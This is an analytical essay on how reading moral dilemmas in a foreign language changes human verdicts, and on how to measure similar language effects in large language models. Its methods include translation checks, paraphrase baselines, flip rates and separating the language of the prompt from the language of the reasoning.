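The last row shows that guessing lowers both U and D, so a fall in both scores may mean only that some people lost track of the story. Guessing can also leave the permissive rate almost unchanged, as it does here, so a researcher who looked only at the verdicts would miss it.

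### What the component studies found

In the six experiments of *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017) used process dissociation to measure deontological (D) and utilitarian (U) tendencies separately in native speakers of German, English and Spanish. According to the summary in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, D was lower in the foreign language in all six experiments, and U was lower in three. In *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies*, Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018) found that both D and U were lower in the foreign language.

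These results count heavily against the deliberation explanation, which predicts a higher U. Other evidence also counts against it. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the foreign language increased pushing by 27 points even among people who solved none of the reasoning puzzles. Rehren's meta-analysis of 44 studies, which Dias Costa cites, found that manipulating how people process a dilemma had no significant overall effect on their verdicts. So even if a foreign language made people think harder, it isn't clear that this would make them more permissive.

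The fall in U is harder to interpret. Hayakawa and colleagues tentatively attribute it to the mental effort of reading a foreign language, because the fall was larger among less proficient readers. Guessing would produce the same pattern and would also lower D.

Kirova and colleagues measured English proficiency with a standardized test, which helps check whether guessing explains the effect. Their 237 Russian speakers judged ten pairs of dilemmas. On the standard versions, the permissive rate was 42% in Russian and 50% in English. D was about a third of a standard deviation lower in English, while U was nearly the same. Among weaker readers, U was lower in English too, but the fall in D did not depend significantly on the test score. If guessing had caused the whole effect, the better readers should have shown little change in either score.

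People who reported understanding the English stories better scored higher on both U and D, as expected if poor understanding led to random answers. The most reasonable interpretation is that a second language lowers resistance to harm even in people who read it well, and that poor comprehension adds some noise, which lowers U.

Peressotti and colleagues compared English with Venetian, a regional language, in a study of 608 Italian speakers. Most of the Venetian speakers had learned it before the age of five. D fell from 0.74 in Italian to 0.69 in English, and from 0.77 in Italian to 0.70 in Venetian. U fell by about 0.03 in each case, which was not statistically significant. If that small fall was real and came from guessing, about 8% of people were guessing, which would account for roughly half of the fall in D.

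Verdicts on the standard dilemmas did not change significantly in either language, as Hayakawa and colleagues had also found. So a second language can change how people weigh a dilemma without changing how often they say yes. Peressotti and colleagues suspect that mixing the two kinds of dilemma affects the answers to the standard ones.

The method also depends on researchers and participants agreeing about which harms are justified. One story involves an abortion to avoid a possible economic burden. The designers expected people to reject the abortion, but 78.5% of participants in Italy found it appropriate, so Peressotti and colleagues had to drop the story.

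### Where people learn the rules

Peressotti and colleagues attribute the similar results for English and Venetian to where Italians use them. Neither is used much in Italian schools, public institutions or national media, where people acquire many of their moral views. Emotion is a less likely explanation, because earlier work found that regional languages are no less emotional than Italian.

This does not fit well with the version of the rule explanation that Geipel and colleagues favour. They stress what parents tell young children, and many Venetian speakers must have heard their first prohibitions in Venetian.

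A study from Tanzania raises the opposite difficulty. In *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 103 people whose native language was Chagga, a local language that schools do not teach, and whose second language was Swahili, the national language. Participants rated a man who sacrificed one villager to save five people from a wildebeest stampede. On a ten-point scale, they judged him 1.15 points more moral when they heard the story in Swahili than in Chagga. If public institutions were the main source of moral rules, Swahili should have brought those rules to mind more strongly and made the man look worse.

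The Tanzanian study was small, nobody independently checked the translation, and judging someone else's act may differ from deciding what to do oneself. The study is too weak to refute the institutional explanation, but it shows that "less access to rules" still describes the effect more than it explains its cause.

### The CNI model

In process dissociation dilemmas, causing harm always requires action, so a lower D could reflect either less resistance to harm or a greater readiness to act. The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* describes in detail, separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

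Each story has four versions. In one story, a hospital director has to decide what to do about a student infected with a contagious virus. In two of the versions, the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill her, so a norm forbids giving it. In the other two, she will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus, so a norm requires action. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes nothing worse than severe stomach cramps in the other.

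Someone guided by norms refuses to give the drug and sends the student home, however dangerous the virus is. Someone guided by consequences gives the drug and keeps her in quarantine if the virus is deadly, but withholds the drug and sends her home if it is mild. Someone who prefers not to get involved does nothing in all four versions. The model estimates the probability that consequences decide the answer, the probability that norms decide it if consequences don't, and the probability of inaction if neither does.

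Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski applied this model to the foreign-language effect in 2019, and Hennig and Hütter published a related analysis in 2021. Later summaries agree that both studies found lower sensitivity to norms, but here too they disagree about sensitivity to consequences. According to Dias Costa, both studies found that it was also lower. Kirova and colleagues report that one of the earlier modelling studies, apparently one of these two, found no such reduction.

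Feng, Liu and Nolasco (2025), in *Revisiting the foreign language effect on moral decision-making*, looked at answers that defy both norms and consequences. In the hospital story, this would mean giving the student the lethal drug, or letting her die, to spare others the risk of stomach cramps. They reanalysed data from an earlier study and found that such answers were more common in the foreign language. These answers also statistically explained part of the language effect in four types of analysis, including process dissociation and the CNI model.

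This makes it more plausible that careless or confused answers contribute to the effect. But part of the result may follow from how the scores are calculated. In process dissociation, the rate of accepting harm that isn't worth it is 1 − R_c, and the formulas for U and D also use R_c. In the CNI model, answers that defy both consequences and norms can occur only when neither has determined the response, so they become more common whenever C and N fall. People who feel a rule less strongly will sometimes give such answers even if they understand every word. Adding a few simple non-moral questions to the same questionnaire would help distinguish them from people who are confused.

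### Why the footbridge dilemma changes more

Even if a second language weakened both resistance to harm and concern for outcomes, the two changes might not cancel out. Białek and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that resistance and concern both have a strength of 8 in the switch dilemma. If a foreign language weakens each by a quarter, both fall to 6 and remain in balance. In the footbridge dilemma, resistance starts at 10 and concern at 8. The same proportional reduction lowers them to 7.5 and 6, so the gap narrows from 2 to 1.5 and more people will push.

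The example works only if people respond to the difference between the two strengths, not their ratio, which is the same for 10 to 8 as for 7.5 to 6. The Tanzanian data don't help decide which they respond to, because the language effect was not significantly larger when the man caused the harm more directly. Still, the example shows that the footbridge effect can occur without more concern for outcomes, or even a selective loss of resistance to harm.

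### Marks of the human effect

The following signs would help identify the same effect elsewhere, such as in a language model. The first three have the strongest evidence.

- **A rise in permissive verdicts on the footbridge dilemma, with little or no change on the switch dilemma.** This helps to rule out random answers and a habit of saying yes.
- **Dependence on which language is the second one.** No single language should make everyone more permissive.
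- **Stable answers to non-moral questions of similar length and difficulty.** If these answers deteriorate as well, poor comprehension is the likelier cause.
- **A lower D without a higher U.** Harm becomes more acceptable even when it achieves little. U may fall as well, but then it is harder to rule out guessing.
- **Milder judgments of ordinary rule-breaking.** Keeping a lost wallet or jumping a queue should seem less wrong, although neither serves a greater good.

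## Translating a dilemma and measuring the change in verdicts

In people, the clearest sign of a foreign-language effect is a rise in permissive verdicts on the footbridge dilemma with no change on the switch dilemma. A language model can produce the same pattern when only the English wording of the question changes. When Himmelreich changed "Should I…?" to "Is it morally permissible…?", GPT-4o-mini's permissive verdicts on the footbridge dilemma rose from 7% to 92%, while it accepted the switch sacrifice every time under both wordings. With the same change, permissive verdicts from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, rose from 2% to 53% on the footbridge dilemma and stayed at 100% on the switch dilemma.

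If a translator renders "Should I push?" as something closer to "Is it permissible to push?", verdicts could become far more permissive on the footbridge dilemma alone. A researcher could easily mistake this change for the effect of language seen in people.

The rewording affects models differently, so no fixed correction would solve the problem. It raised GPT-4o's share of permissive verdicts on the switch dilemma from 14% to 99%, mostly because refusals and unclear answers disappeared. On the footbridge dilemma, the share stayed at 0%.

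### What a translator can change

The verdict question is probably the riskiest sentence to translate, because other languages distinguish "should", "permissible" and "appropriate" differently from English. In German, *soll ich?* is a request for an instruction, while *sollte ich?* is a request for advice. Spanish *¿debo?* is closer to "must I?" and *¿debería?* to "should I?" The most natural German for "is it permissible?" is *darf man?*, which covers legal as well as moral permission. *Angemessen*, a common German word for "appropriate", can also mean "proportionate", which may prompt a reader to weigh one death against five.

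Farid and colleagues had to make such choices in 48 prompt templates, one for each of eight datasets in each of six languages. In one Hindi template, the model must choose which of two acts is morally more *uchit*, a word that ranges in meaning from "suitable" to "right". In a Chinese template for a different task, it must judge whether an excuse is *heli*, or "reasonable". Li and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the verdict question identical in every condition, apparently in English. This removes one source of error, but a Chinese user would not normally type a Chinese story inside English instructions.

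Translators may also have to choose a level of formality, which the English "you" doesn't mark. In German, "You are standing on a footbridge" requires either the familiar *du* or the formal *Sie*, and Hindi has three levels. A formal version may read like an official questionnaire and lead to more cautious answers, but this is a guess that needs a separate test.

Grammatical gender can add a fact to the story. The "large stranger" on the bridge has no stated sex in English, but in Spanish becomes either a man (*un desconocido*) or a woman (*una desconocida*). In Russian, a narrator who writes "I saw" reveals their sex, since a man writes *ya uvidel* and a woman *ya uvidela*. Such details sometimes change a model's verdict. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five recent models ten stories in three versions each, which differed in a detail such as gender,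 age or nationality. When four of the models answered without extended reasoning, their verdicts differed between versions for one to three of the ten stories.

Idioms can also convey judgment. Li and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and told the translating model to write colloquial Chinese with cultural adaptation where appropriate. In one post, the narrator complains that a sister-in-law "lives at home" while her bills are paid for her. In the Chinese version, she is about sixty and "lies flat" at home, slang for having given up striving. The quoted English sentence gives no age and is less scornful. A model that reads the Chinese may therefore side more readily with the narrator, and most of the models did side with the narrator more in Chinese than in English. One example cannot show that the translations generally lean this way,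 but it illustrates the kind of change to look for.

A translator who spells out what the original only hints at may change the result too. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience*, ratings varied more between languages for stories that hinted at failing institutions than for ordinary personal conflicts. Stories that named the failure outright did not vary significantly more than the personal conflicts. (The direct comparison between hinting and naming fell short of significance, so this is suggestive only.)

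### The procedure

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Translate every dilemma with at least two systems, preferably from different developers, or with one system and a professional translator.
2. Have someone, or another system, translate each version back without seeing the original. Look for changes in who acts, what they know and how certain the outcome is.
3. Ask bilingual speakers to compare the moral content. "Is this a good translation?" is too vague. They should say whether the harm sounds equally violent, whether the victim seems equally innocent, and whether the final question asks for advice, permission or a judgment.
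4. Have native speakers write at least one paraphrase of each dilemma in every language, keeping the verdict question equivalent.
5. Run all the versions in the same period, in mixed order and several times each. Record the model version and any identifier of the server configuration, as Himmelreich recommends after seeing GPT-4o's answers change within nine days.
6. Count yes, no, unclear answers and refusals separately for each language.

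In step 4, "Should I push?" and "Is it permissible to push?" do not count as paraphrases, because they are different questions. Including both would inflate the paraphrase baseline and could hide a real difference between languages. They are better compared in a separate test. If switching between them in English reproduces the difference between English and Hindi, the Hindi phrasing is a likely cause.

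Translating back catches obvious errors but can hide subtle ones. If a trolley story contains a slightly wrong word, a system may restore the familiar English phrase, since its training data probably includes the story many times. The results still help decide what a bilingual speaker should check. Farid and colleagues translated a dictionary of moral words into five languages and back, and scored how close the returned words were to the originals. Hindi had the highest average similarity, at 0.81, and Arabic the lowest, at 0.68. Native speakers then checked the ambiguous and low-confidence words.

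A model's explanations can also help identify a faulty version of a dilemma. In one of Farid and colleagues' examples, a person stops exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. A model judged this reasonable in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, but not in Arabic. In Arabic, it explained that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason for stopping, so the model seems to have judged the wrong decision. The translation or the model's Arabic could be at fault, but a difference in moral standards probably doesn't explain the verdict.

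### What translation checks can exclude

Li and colleagues report an unusually full set of checks, starting with embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The average score was 0.71 between English stories and their Chinese translations, and 0.79 between Chinese stories and their English translations.

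These scores are hard to interpret, whether low or high. "Frenemy" and its Chinese counterpart "plastic sister" scored only 0.43, although the translation is good. A longer passage about a house scored 0.77, yet the Chinese version says the narrator bought it "before marriage", which the quoted English does not. In China, property bought before marriage generally remains the buyer's own, so the added phrase could affect who seems to be in the right.

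Farid and colleagues plotted embeddings for small samples of ten scenarios and found that translations of the same scenario lay close together. This shows that the stories remained recognisably the same in translation. Such a plot could not reveal a change from "should" to "may", because that change would hardly move a point.

The second check concerned moral content. Five language models rated every story in both languages on six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and authority. The ratings correlated at 0.89 for the English stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones, with almost no average shift. Large errors in opposite directions could still cancel out in the average, and a correlation of 0.83 leaves about a third of the variation unshared, although some of that must be noise in the ratings. Two of the five models had also made the translations and may have missed their own mistakes.

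Li and colleagues argue that the average shift in moral ratings, at less than 0.025 standard deviations, is tiny compared with effects above 1.6. But the 1.6 figure measures how much more lenient the models were than human judges, not a difference between languages. The corresponding figure for the change from English to Chinese was 0.64, but that isn't directly comparable either, because it describes variation between models instead of between stories.

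In the third and most persuasive check, Li and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Google Translate on eight of the nine models. The main experiment varied the language of the story and the language of the model's reasoning separately, and the reasoning language shifted the verdicts 2.07 times as much as the story language did. With Google Translate the ratio was 2.33, so the main ratio doesn't seem to depend on which system made the translations.

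The size of the overall change was less stable than the ratio, which can stay the same under a second translator even if both of the effects behind it change. When both the story and the reasoning changed from English to Chinese, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell by an average of 5.6 points with the original translations and 2.6 points with Google's. Li and colleagues describe the two results as close, and the difference could be due to chance. However, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 7.4 points, so the choice of translator might also account for half the change or more.

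Two co-authors who speak both languages also reviewed a random sample and judged that the translations preserved the meaning and moral framing. Independent reviewers who did not know the hypothesis would have been better, but no set of checks could rule out a difference that every competent translator would introduce because the language has no neutral alternative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translation can still alter tone and framing, and they single out the contrast between casual Reddit English and formal Chinese prose.

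### The paraphrase baseline

Even a perfect translation changes the wording of a dilemma, and rewording it in the same language sometimes changes a model's verdict. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) therefore measures consistency between paraphrases and consistency between languages separately. The second measure is based on the assumption that someone fluent in several languages would answer translations of a question similarly. Evidence from people suggests that this assumption is reasonable for most questions, but not entirely for the footbridge dilemma.

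Recent models can be fairly stable under paraphrase. Madur wrote two English versions of ten scenarios and gave them to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, with and without extended reasoning. Each model kept its verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs in each setting, and verdicts flipped in 6 of the 100 comparisons. With only ten pairs, though, one flip is compatible with a true flip rate anywhere from almost 0% to about 45%.

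Madur also ran every prompt three times. Verdicts differed between identical runs on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and some differed even at a setting that should make the output repeatable. A study that runs each version once will count such differences as effects of wording or language.

In Farid and colleagues' English-origin datasets, verdicts differed from the English ones on 18% of items in Spanish, 20% in Russian, and 21% in Chinese. They report no paraphrase baseline, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to language. Madur's 6% can't be used as the baseline because it comes from other stories and mostly larger models.

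Farid and colleagues point out that disagreement persists in UniMoral, a dataset they describe as native to each of its languages. But verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed from one another on only 9% to 13% of its items. We would expect this if translation caused part of the disagreement in other datasets, although the datasets also differ in other ways. A verdict can flip only between two versions of the same story, so if the UniMoral stories correspond closely enough to count flips, someone still has to show that they are equivalent.

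Suppose a researcher has 200 dilemmas, each in two English wordings and one Hindi version. The verdict flips on 24 dilemmas (12%) between the two English wordings and on 38 (19%) between English and Hindi. The excess is 14 dilemmas, or 7 percentage points. If 15 of the dilemmas flip in both comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about 1.5 to 12.5 points. The Hindi version therefore probably changes more verdicts than rewording the English does, but the difference to be explained is much smaller than 19%.

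Even this comparison is incomplete, because the model may be more sensitive to wording in Hindi. For a given dilemma, let p be the share of English wordings that get a yes and q the share of Hindi wordings that do. The chances that two randomly chosen wordings get different verdicts are then:

- two English wordings: 2p(1 − p)
- two Hindi wordings: 2q(1 − q)
- one English and one Hindi wording: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

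The third quantity exceeds the average of the first two by (p − q)². The right baseline is therefore the average of the two paraphrase rates, and any excess over it means the model answers yes more often in one language than in the other.

If Hindi paraphrases also flip 12% of the time, the excess remains 7 points. That could mean complete reversals on 14 dilemmas, or a change of 50 percentage points in the chance of a yes on 56 dilemmas, since 0.5² × 56 is also 14. But if Hindi paraphrases flip 26% of the time, the average baseline is 19% and the excess is zero. The model would then just be less reliable in Hindi, but a researcher who wrote paraphrases only in English would have reported a language effect.

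### Flip rate and net change

The flip rate is the share of dilemmas on which the verdict changes. The net change is the difference between the overall shares of permissive verdicts. In the example, the 38 flips between English and Hindi might look like this:

| | Yes in Hindi | No in Hindi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in English | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| No in English | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

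The model gives a permissive verdict on 45% of the dilemmas in English and 46% in Hindi. The net change is 1 percentage point even though the flip rate is 19%, because 20 verdicts became permissive and 18 stopped being permissive. If 33 had become permissive and 5 had stopped being permissive, the flip rate would be the same but the net change would be 14 percentage points.

Both patterns occur in Li and colleagues' results for the Reddit stories. Claude Sonnet 4 condemned the narrator in 42.7% of cases when everything was in English and 44.8% when the story and reasoning were in Chinese. Its flip rate was 15.6%, with roughly 9% of the verdicts becoming harsher and 7% milder. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had a flip rate of 20.9%, not much higher, but its share of condemnations fell from 29.9% to 14.8%. About 18% of its verdicts became milder and only 3% harsher.

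Changes in individual models' verdicts can also cancel out in an average. When Li and colleagues changed only the language of the story, they found almost no overall shift in verdicts, partly because some models became harsher and others more lenient.

Costa and colleagues had each participant read the dilemmas in one language, so their experiments measured the net change in verdicts and could not count flips. The human effect of about 10 points should therefore be compared with the model's net change on similar dilemmas, which is 1 point in this example, rather than with its flip rate of 19%. The flip rate is more relevant to someone who relies on the model's advice in a particular case, since it makes little difference to them that another user's verdict changed in the opposite direction.

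### Refusals that differ by language

A refusal can be specific to one model in one language. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a test published on an online forum in 2026, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to score social topics, such as abortion and democracy, from 0 to 100. Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi, and no other combination of model and language produced a refusal every time. The test did not use dilemmas, but the same could happen with a story about killing.

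Dropping those refusals would remove Hindi from the comparison. Twenty identical results also do not show that Hindi itself caused the refusals, because one phrase in the translated prompt might have triggered them. Running a few paraphrases of the Hindi prompt could test this.

Partial refusals are easier to overlook. Li and colleagues excluded refusals together with malformed answers and technical failures, which left 762 to 847 valid verdicts per condition for the 847 Reddit stories. The condition with the fewest valid verdicts was missing a tenth of the stories, which is a large share when only 16% to 37% of verdicts flipped.

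Missing answers can also distort the baseline. If a model answers all 200 dilemmas in English but refuses 40 in Hindi, the flip rate between the languages covers only the other 160. The refused dilemmas may well be the most contested ones, where verdicts also flip most often between English paraphrases. The researcher should recalculate the English baseline on the same 160 dilemmas and report the 40 refusals separately as a difference between the languages.

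## Separating the language of the question from the language of the reasoning

When a model judges an English dilemma in English and then its Chinese translation in Chinese, it reads a different text and also writes out its reasoning in a different language before giving a verdict. Li and colleagues separated these two changes in the paternity-test story by also asking for Chinese reasoning about the English version and English reasoning about the Chinese version. The model sided with the parents only when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever version it had read.

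### The two-by-two design

The design crosses two prompt languages with two reasoning languages, which gives four conditions. With the two mixed conditions, researchers can change one language while holding the other fixed.

Let Y(p, r) be the share of permissive verdicts, or of any other verdict of interest, when the dilemma is in language p and the reasoning is in language r. For languages A and B, Li and colleagues define the two effects as follows:

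prompt-language effect = ½ × ( |Y(B, A) − Y(A, A)| + |Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)| )

reasoning-language effect = ½ × ( |Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)| + |Y(B, B) − Y(B, A)| )

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Suppose a model gives these shares of permissive verdicts on a set of sacrificial dilemmas (the numbers are invented):

| | English reasoning | Hindi reasoning |
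|---|---|---|
| English dilemmas | 40% | 52% |
| Hindi dilemmas | 36% | 54% |

Switching the dilemmas from English to Hindi changes the rate by 4 points when the model reasons in English and by 2 points when it reasons in Hindi, so the prompt-language effect averages 3 points. Switching the reasoning to Hindi changes the rate by 12 points when the dilemmas are in English and by 18 points when they are in Hindi, so the reasoning-language effect averages 15 points. A researcher who tested only conditions where the dilemmas and the reasoning were in the same language would see the rate rise from 40% to 54%, but could not tell whether the language of the dilemmas or of the reasoning was responsible.

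The two effects add up to 18 points, but the rise is only 14, because the prompt language lowered the rate in one comparison and raised it in the other, and taking absolute values removes the signs. With the signs kept, the average effects are −1 and +15. Signed averages always add up to the difference between the matched conditions, which is 14 points here. Both versions are worth reporting, since the absolute one measures how unstable a model is and the signed one shows which way it moves.

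Absolute values also make noise look like an effect, because a chance difference in either direction counts as positive. If about 18% of the 847 dilemmas flip between two conditions, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of a little over 1 point.

### Results for English and Chinese

Li and colleagues used 847 Reddit posts and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, which they rewrote as first-person stories in the same style. They ran nine models from 2025 in all four conditions and measured how often each model condemned the narrator. (Another four models took part only in the matched conditions. Two of them would not reason in Chinese when told to, and the other two produce no separate reasoning.)

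In both sets of dilemmas, the reasoning language shifted the rate about twice as much as the story language:

| Dilemmas | Reasoning language | Story language | Recomputed from the published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 7.16 points | 3.46 points | 11.3 and 7.2 points |
| Chinese benchmark | 6.88 points | 3.34 points | 6.2 and 2.0 points |

The last column applies the formulas to the rates that Li and colleagues publish for each model, and the results do not match their averages. The reasoning language still has the larger effect, by a factor of about 1.6 for the Reddit stories and 3 for the Chinese ones. At least one set of published rates looks wrong. Grok 4's rates imply that changing the reasoning language moved its condemnation rate by 19 points on the Reddit stories, yet only 12% of its verdicts flipped. A net change can't be larger than the share of verdicts that changed, unless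 the two figures cover different stories. We can therefore be more confident that the reasoning language has the larger effect than that its effect is twice as large.

The average also hides large differences between models. These are the published condemnation rates for three of them on the Reddit stories, with the effects rounded to whole points:

| Model | All English | Only reasoning in Chinese | Only story in Chinese | All Chinese | Story effect | Reasoning effect |
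|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 33.7% | 57.4% | 30.9% | 3 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 37.1% | 34.6% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 3 | 2 |

Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, became far more lenient whenever it reasoned in Chinese, while the language of the story hardly affected its overall rate. Claude's rate barely depended on either language. Qwen3 changed substantially only when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. An average of two differences does not show this combined effect.

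On the Reddit stories, however, changing the story language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language (an average of 18.3% and 17.8%), and on the Chinese dilemmas it flipped more (16.1% and 13.1%). The flips caused by story language mostly cancelled out, while those caused by reasoning language went more often in one direction. In a subset of the Reddit data, 68% of the verdicts that flipped with the reasoning language went from condemning the narrator in English to excusing them in Chinese.

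The comparison of flip rates slightly understates the effect of the reasoning language relative to that of the story language, because changing the story language replaces every word of the story, while changing the reasoning language alters only a short instruction. Li and colleagues have no paraphrase baseline, so they can't subtract the flips that rewording alone would cause.

Nemotron Nano, a small model from Nvidia, flipped its verdicts on about 23% of the Reddit stories whether the story language, the reasoning language, or both changed. If the two languages had separate effects, changing both should usually flip more verdicts than changing one. A model whose verdicts are unstable on a fixed set of borderline stories would produce this pattern, and might do so after any change to the prompt.

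### Harsher or milder, with similar priorities

A model that condemns fewer people in Chinese might weigh moral concerns differently, or it might weigh them the same way but judge less severely overall. To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues reused the moral ratings from their translation check, splitting authority into family authority and authority in wider society. They then fitted a regression for each model and condition that predicted the verdicts from the resulting seven ratings. The intercept measures how readily the model condemns a narrator whose story scores zero on every concern, and each coefficient measures how much one concern changes the verdict.

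Ernie's intercept on the Reddit stories fell from 0.22 in English to −0.73 when only the reasoning was in Chinese. These log-odds correspond to a 55% and a 33% chance of condemnation, close to Ernie's actual rates.

The order of the seven coefficients changed much less. The average rank correlation between conditions was 0.88, and no model fell below 0.82. With seven items, three swaps between neighbours in the ranking would produce a correlation of roughly 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly kept their priorities but changed how harshly they applied them.

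This reading is plausible, and it fits the finding that the same borderline stories tend to flip under either change. But the ranking is a coarse measure. Care had a coefficient of around −1 for most models in every condition, while several others were close to zero, so Care was always going to rank first. The ratings also describe the stories rather than the models' reasoning, so a model could reach a verdict through a new argument without changing these coefficients much.

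Li and colleagues give examples in which the arguments differ. In one, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. A model condemned her for violating his privacy when the story and the reasoning were both in English, but excused her when both were in Chinese, because she had acted out of concern for truth and responsibility within the family. Li and colleagues present such cases as evidence of the effect of reasoning language, but they chose cases with large shifts, and the language of the story had changed along with the language of the reasoning. The mixed conditions, with the story in one language and the reasoning in the other, would be needed to show which change produced the new argument.

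### A war game in English and Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, applied the same design to a decision about nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. It reads a fixed history of nine rounds and chooses an action for the last round on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch a nuclear strike). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch destroys Beta and guarantees victory. The prompt describes Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

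In one scenario Alpha will lose unless it launches, in another the two sides are tied, and in the third Alpha is so far ahead that it will win anyway. Touchent ran nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, scenario and language. Here the language of the whole prompt changed, without any instruction about the language of the reasoning. Some of the launch rates were:

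| Model and scenario | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

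Three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese in at least one scenario. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini Flash 3 showed no language effect. The first four of these launched in at least 83% of runs in every condition, so their rates had little room to rise, and their tendency to launch may have been too strong for language to matter. Gemini Flash 3's result is more informative because its 79% launch rate in English when Alpha was already winning left room for a change in either direction. Its rate in Japanese was 85%.

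Touchent then ran the two-by-two design on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the scenario where Alpha is already winning, with 30 runs per condition:

| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By the formulas above, the reasoning-language effect is 65 points and the prompt-language effect is 22 points. Touchent concludes that the language the model reasons in drives the effect, not the language of the input. The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because the prompt language probably had a smaller effect of its own. With English reasoning, the launch rate fell from 93% to 80% when the prompt changed from English to Japanese, which could easily be chance. With Japanese reasoning, the same change took launches from 11 in 30 runs to 2 in 30, a difference that would arise by chance only about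 once in a hundred experiments.

The English baseline is a bigger problem. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs with the same English prompt. For the two-by-two design, Touchent added an emphatic instruction to write all internal analysis in a given language. When that language was English, the model launched in 93% of runs, although the prompt was still in English and the model had presumably already been reasoning in English. Adding the instruction therefore raised launches by 53 points, almost as much as switching the reasoning from English to Japanese lowered them (56 points).

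Touchent suggests that forcing deliberate analysis in English pushes the model further towards treating the launch as an optimization problem. That may be right, and holding the instruction constant across the four conditions is a sensible precaution. But it remains unclear whether reasoning in Japanese restrained the model, or whether the English instruction pushed it towards launching and the Japanese instruction did not. With an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, the model launched 37% of the time, about as often as with the plain English prompt.

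### Is it the memory of Hiroshima?

Touchent attributes the Japanese result to culture. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centres on victims, and the language has a prefix, *hibaku-*, that marks people and things as exposed to the bomb. It is used in words for bombed pianos, streetcars and buildings, some of which have Japanese Wikipedia articles with no English counterpart. A model that reasons in Japanese might draw on these associations even if nobody mentions them.

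Some of the models' answers fit this account. In the scenario where Alpha is already winning, Claude Sonnet's stated reasons contained moral vocabulary in 80% of Japanese runs, compared with 43% of English runs. In one Japanese answer, it wrote that there was no reason to incur the "moral cost" of a launch. In the scenario where Alpha is losing, Claude Opus sometimes accepted defeat in Japanese runs because a launch would annihilate Beta's civilians.

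Other results fit this explanation less well. French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches from 40% to 0%, and its French answers used moral vocabulary even more often (93%), although France has no comparable memory of being bombed. When Alpha was losing, Claude Opus launched less often in French and Portuguese as well as in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 provides the best evidence for an effect specific to Japanese, because it launched every time in French and Portuguese. But by Touchent's account, its Japanese reasoning was only that a launch was strategically unnecessary, with no mention of victims or morality.

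The word "Hiroshima" appeared in Japanese in only one of 8,646 reasoning texts. Touchent takes this to mean that the culture works through tone and vocabulary instead of recalled facts. But the word's rarity gives little support to a cultural explanation, because frequent mentions would also have been taken as evidence for one.

Farid and colleagues found similar written reasoning across languages, which is another reason for caution, although they did not test Japanese. Concern for outcomes dominated in five of their six languages, and duties and rules came first only in Hindi. If reasoning in a language reliably reflected its speakers' moral culture, we would expect more variety.

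A direct test of whether nuclear memory explains the effect would replace the nuclear weapon with another that kills as many people, such as a nerve agent. Nuclear memory should matter less there, so if using Japanese still reduced attacks as much, the explanation would have to be more general. Touchent tested only nuclear scenarios and acknowledges that the effect may not extend to others.

### What else the reasoning instruction changes

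Researchers can't change a model's reasoning language directly. They usually ask the model to reason in a particular language, and the request may have effects of its own.

Li and colleagues' instruction began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which names a language but also invites the model to play a Chinese person. Some explanations read as if the model had done so. In one Reddit story, a couple asks relatives who are staying with them not to shower together. The story doesn't indicate that the family is Chinese, but a model working entirely in Chinese defended the hosts on the grounds that shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture.

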